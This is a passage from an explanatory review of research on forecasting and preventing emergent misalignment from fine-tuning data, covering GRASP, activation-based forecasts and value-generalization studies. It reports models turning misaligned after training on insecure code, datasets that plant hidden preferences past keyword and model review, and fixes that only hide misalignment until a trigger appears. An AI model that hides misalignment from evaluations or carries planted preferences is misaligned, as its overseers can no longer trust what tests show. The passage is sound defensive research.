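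For a feature S that appears in every example of a task T, we can measure how unusual the combination is with −log P(S | T), estimated from outside data. To use invented numbers, if half of all insecure code elsewhere is in Python, a dataset of insecure code written entirely in Python scores 0.7. If only one piece of insecure code in 200 has deliberately hidden flaws, a dataset where every example has them scores 5.3. An educational purpose would score close to 0 if the comparison used code that people had requested for a security class, because almost all of that code has an educational purpose.

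The comparison must use outside data from the same task. If the outside data were ordinary code, the vulnerabilities would also look unusual, even though the developer asked for them. Suitable data may be hard to find because few collections of code record why a programmer left a flaw in the code.

EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, covers 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, 12 of which have a matched control with the same prompts but harmless answers. Fine-tuning on the controls caused almost no misalignment. Pooling a dataset with its control would vary the harmfulness of the answers while keeping the prompts the same. But building a matched control requires first deciding which part of the data is harmful.

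### Finding the factor from a first fine-tune

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a way to find the unwanted factor without naming it. Their causal graph begins with the curator's intent, C, which determines both the task, T, and the persona, S. Fine-tuning then builds both into the model's parameters, which determine its later behaviour. The effect spreads because, in their account, a model's answer y to a prompt x averages over the personas p it might adopt:

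P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x).

Before fine-tuning, the probability of a persona, P(p | x), depends on the prompt. For example, a child's question makes a teacher persona more likely. Fine-tuning on examples that all share one persona raises that persona's probability for every prompt, including those on subjects the dataset never covered.

The method uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition, ΔW, to each of many weight matrices. Each example pushes ΔW in some direction, its gradient. The researchers assume that this push is the sum of a persona part and a task part, and they make three further assumptions:

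1. **The persona is coherent.** Its part of the push has the same direction in every example, and only its strength varies. The average strength is ᾱ.
2. **The task is complex.** Its average push has a total size of ‖μ‖, but this is spread over r directions, one for each kind of vulnerability, for example. The push in any single direction is therefore at most ‖μ‖/√r. What remains is random variation between examples, which averages out.
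3. **The spurious link is surprising.** The persona's push is much stronger than the task's, because the pretrained model did not expect this persona to accompany this task.

The third assumption provides the outside comparison, which is with the pretrained model's expectations rather than a second dataset. The researchers argue that safety training makes a harmful persona even more surprising, because the training has just taught the model to avoid one.

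A matrix such as ΔW can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The directions are its singular vectors, and the strengths are its singular values. The main theorem states that the strongest pattern is close to the persona. If u₁ and v₁ are the top singular vectors of ΔW, and u and v are the persona's true directions, then

|u₁·u| × |v₁·v| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − noise,

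where a product of 1 is a perfect match. The argument runs as follows:

1. Over N examples, the persona's pushes add up to Nᾱ along a single pair of directions.
2. The task's average push adds up to at most N‖μ‖/√r along any pair, and the random variation adds only about √N.
3. The strongest pattern in ΔW must be at least as strong as the total along the persona's directions. A pattern that pointed elsewhere would lose most of the persona's contribution, and the task and the noise are too weak to make up the difference.

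For example, if the persona's push is four times as strong as the task's and the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.9 before allowing for noise. Adding examples reduces the noise but doesn't change the other error. The theorem works best for factors that every example shares, and checks within the dataset miss these factors.

### Removing the link

The researchers' method for removing the unwanted link, GRASP, has three stages:

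1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Record the top singular vectors, u₁ and v₁, of each ΔW, and discard everything else from this run.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, but subtract from each gradient g its component along the recorded directions: g − (u₁ᵀg v₁)·u₁v₁ᵀ.

The second fine-tune can't add reliance on the persona along those directions, but it leaves any reliance the pretrained model already had there. The researchers prefer this to deleting the persona from the model's internal activity, because the model may need it for legitimate purposes. They prove that, under their assumptions, the subtraction removes at most about 1/√r of the task's average push.

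GRASP was tested on insecure code with a 32-billion-parameter model, and on subtly wrong medical advice and the skewed Reddit data with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: misaligned answers to general questions | 59.1% | 0% |
| The same, leaving out incoherent answers | 4.0% | 0% |
| Insecure code: vulnerable completions, the trained task | 93.9% | 92.3% |
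| Medical advice: misaligned answers, leaving out incoherent ones | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Medical advice: fit to the trained style, out of 5 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Reddit: probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| Reddit: substance of financial advice, out of 5 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The 59.1% figure overstates the original problem, because the gap between the first two rows implies that most of those answers were incoherent. In the Reddit experiment, the probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336 before fine-tuning, so GRASP removed more than half of the drift. The model fine-tuned with GRASP also gave better financial advice than the one fine-tuned the ordinary way, but both gave worse advice than the original model, which scored 1.69.

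More impressively, GRASP outperformed a method that used labels. For that method, the researchers located the persona from answers a judge had marked as aligned or misaligned, then blocked that direction in the same way. After one pass through the insecure code, 0.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, but this rose to 3.3% after two passes. With GRASP, it stayed at 0% after both two and three passes.

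GRASP's warning comes only after a complete trial run, so it can protect the final model, but the first fine-tune must still be run. The warning also needs interpretation, because every update has a strongest pattern, whether or not it is harmful, and the singular vectors don't identify what that pattern represents. The researchers suggest inspecting the pattern and looking for a clear drop between the first and second singular values. On average, the first was 2.3 times the second for medical advice and 2.8 times for the Reddit data.

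All three datasets were chosen because the assumptions plausibly hold for them, so the results don't show how often a harmless dataset would produce a similar drop. The educational version of the insecure code would be a good test, because a reliable diagnostic should not trigger a warning on it even though its framing is just as constant.

The tests of misalignment were also narrow, with 100 answers to each of eight questions. Domingues and colleagues report that some remedies for emergent misalignment only hide it: the models pass standard evaluations but misbehave when the context resembles the training data or contains another trigger. GRASP may not have this weakness, but if it does, eight general questions would probably not reveal it.

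### Forecasting from activations

A forecast made before any fine-tuning would be more useful as an early warning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to make one from the activations of the untrained model, the numbers that each of its layers computes while processing text. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the training examples through the model and record the activations at the last token of each. Average these over the examples to get one list of numbers, h, for each layer.
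2. Ask the model test questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?". While it answers, replace each layer's activations a with a + αh, where α sets the strength of the effect.
3. Count how often the unwanted behaviour appears. That frequency is the forecast.

Averaging cancels much of what differs between examples and keeps what they share. The method could therefore pick up constant features that an overlap check misses, though this is an inference that the paper does not test. It will also pick up harmless ones, such as the language of the examples.

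The researchers tested the method on datasets that shift a model's preferences toward a target without mentioning it. Keyword searches and a language model that read the examples found nothing suspicious. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B, an open model, named each target.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
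| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the effect, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. All four forecasts were rises of 7 to 13 points, while the actual changes ranged from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89. The method ranked the four changes correctly, but four cases are weak evidence.

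The New York result may be a less serious failure than it seems. Fine-tuning on ordinary data without the hidden preference lowered the figure even further, to 0.8%, so most of the fall came from fine-tuning in general. The hidden preference may have raised the figure slightly, as predicted. A developer who relied on the forecast would still have expected the figure to rise, when in fact it fell.

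The more serious weakness is the choice of α. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as the prediction. A developer making a real forecast would not know which value was best. In a separate test using 32 Reagan examples, the forecast was 18.8% with α at 1, 21.4% at 2 and 3.2% at 3. The last forecast is below the starting rate of 9.4%, so the choice of α can reverse the direction of the forecast. At high values of α, the model starts to produce nonsense.

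False alarms are also hard to judge because, for the ordinary data, the researchers treated changes below a threshold as no change, and the threshold differed between models and tasks.

Another experiment applied the method to code. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.75% of attack prompts. This rose to 45.4% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 47.85% after fine-tuning on secure code, against forecasts of 44.85% and 45.05%. The forecasts correctly predicted a rise in both cases. But the secure code, which should have been the harmless control, raised the rate slightly more than the insecure code did, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method can detect the malicious persona.

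Wang and colleagues say the method uses about 20% of the compute needed for fine-tuning, and the figure ranged from 10% to 27% in four comparisons. It needs so little partly because every example in their datasets carries the hidden preference, so a few examples are enough to find it. They leave mixtures of biased and ordinary examples to future work. If only 2% of the examples carried the signal, averaging would dilute it about fifty-fold.

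### Forecasting from named values

Developers often know which value they are training and want to know what else will change. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies this on a larger scale, using 66 values from the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its models should behave. These include values such as giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting a user's chosen approach after raising concerns.

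The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of four base models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. One training method used 4,000 preference pairs for each value, and the other used 5,000 example answers. The public preference data covered only 49 of the 66 values well enough, so the main comparison uses those 49 as training values and checks all 66 for side effects.

To measure the side effects, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be the original model's score for following a value, between 0 and 1, and let a′ be its score after training on another value. The generalization score is

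- (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rose or stayed the same;
- (a′ − a)/a if it fell.

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1, so it scores 0.25. One that falls from 0.6 to 0.45 has lost a quarter of its starting value, so it scores −0.25. Scoring every pair of values this way gives a table of 49 rows and 66 columns, which is the target for the forecasts.

Each forecast represents a value as a list of numbers and predicts that training on one value will raise others with similar lists. The simplest version computes the list from the value's written description, while the more successful ones use the model's activations. One such list, the persona vector, is the difference between the average activations for answers that support the value and for answers that oppose it.

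The best activation-based forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured side effects, which is much better than chance. Forecasts from written descriptions reached only 0.05, so listing possible side effects by reading the names of the values may be unreliable. Even the best forecasts were far below the limit of about 0.89 for any method based on similarity. That limit exists because similarity is the same in both directions and side effects are not. For example, training on honesty may change tact more than training on tact changes honesty.

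The same study also provides evidence that a trial run on a small model can forecast the side effects of training a larger one. When both models learned from preference pairs, the side effects measured in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had a correlation of 0.93 with those in the 32-billion-parameter version. The correlation was only 0.65 between two runs of the smaller model, one trained on preference pairs and the other on example answers. A small trial run with the same training method thus predicted side effects far better than any comparison of activations, although it had the advantage of sharing its training data and test scenarios with the larger run.

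The value-based forecast can't find a hidden factor in a training set, because its representations are computed from generic examples of each value rather than from the training set. If someone trained a model for thoroughness on examples that all happened to be sycophantic, the forecast would be the same as for a clean dataset. Replacing the generic examples with the real preference pairs improved the persona vectors only slightly and made another activation-based method worse.

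### Named features, trial runs and model access

The methods differ mainly in what a developer must already have.

| Method | What someone must name | Trial fine-tune | Access to the model | Can it find a feature that never varies in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap check within the dataset | The features to compare | No | None | No |
| Comparison with outside data | The features to compare | No | None | Yes, if it is on the list |
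| GRASP | Nothing, though someone must interpret the result | Yes, a complete one | Weights and gradients | Yes, if the three assumptions hold |
| Activation forecast | The behaviour to test for | No | Activations | Possibly |
| Value forecast | The value trained and the values it may affect | No | Activations, for the best versions | No, it does not examine the dataset |

A developer who fine-tunes a closed model through a company's service usually has no access to its weights or activations, and so can use only the methods in the first two rows. Those methods also can't distinguish between checkpoints that respond in opposite ways to the same insecure code. GRASP and the activation-based methods could in principle, but none of the three studies tested this.

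An activation forecast also has to be about a specific behaviour. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, in eight models fine-tuned on the 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which kinds had increased. An accurate forecast of the overall rate could therefore still lead a developer to test for the wrong kind of misbehaviour.

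Their datasets and matched controls could also be used to test early warnings. Researchers could score each dataset before training and check whether the harmful ones ranked above their controls. A language model could probably tell them apart by reading the answers, so the test should also include pairs with the same answers but different implied purposes, such as the malicious and educational versions of the insecure code. An overlap check that counts empty cells would not distinguish that pair, but a comparison with outside data might.
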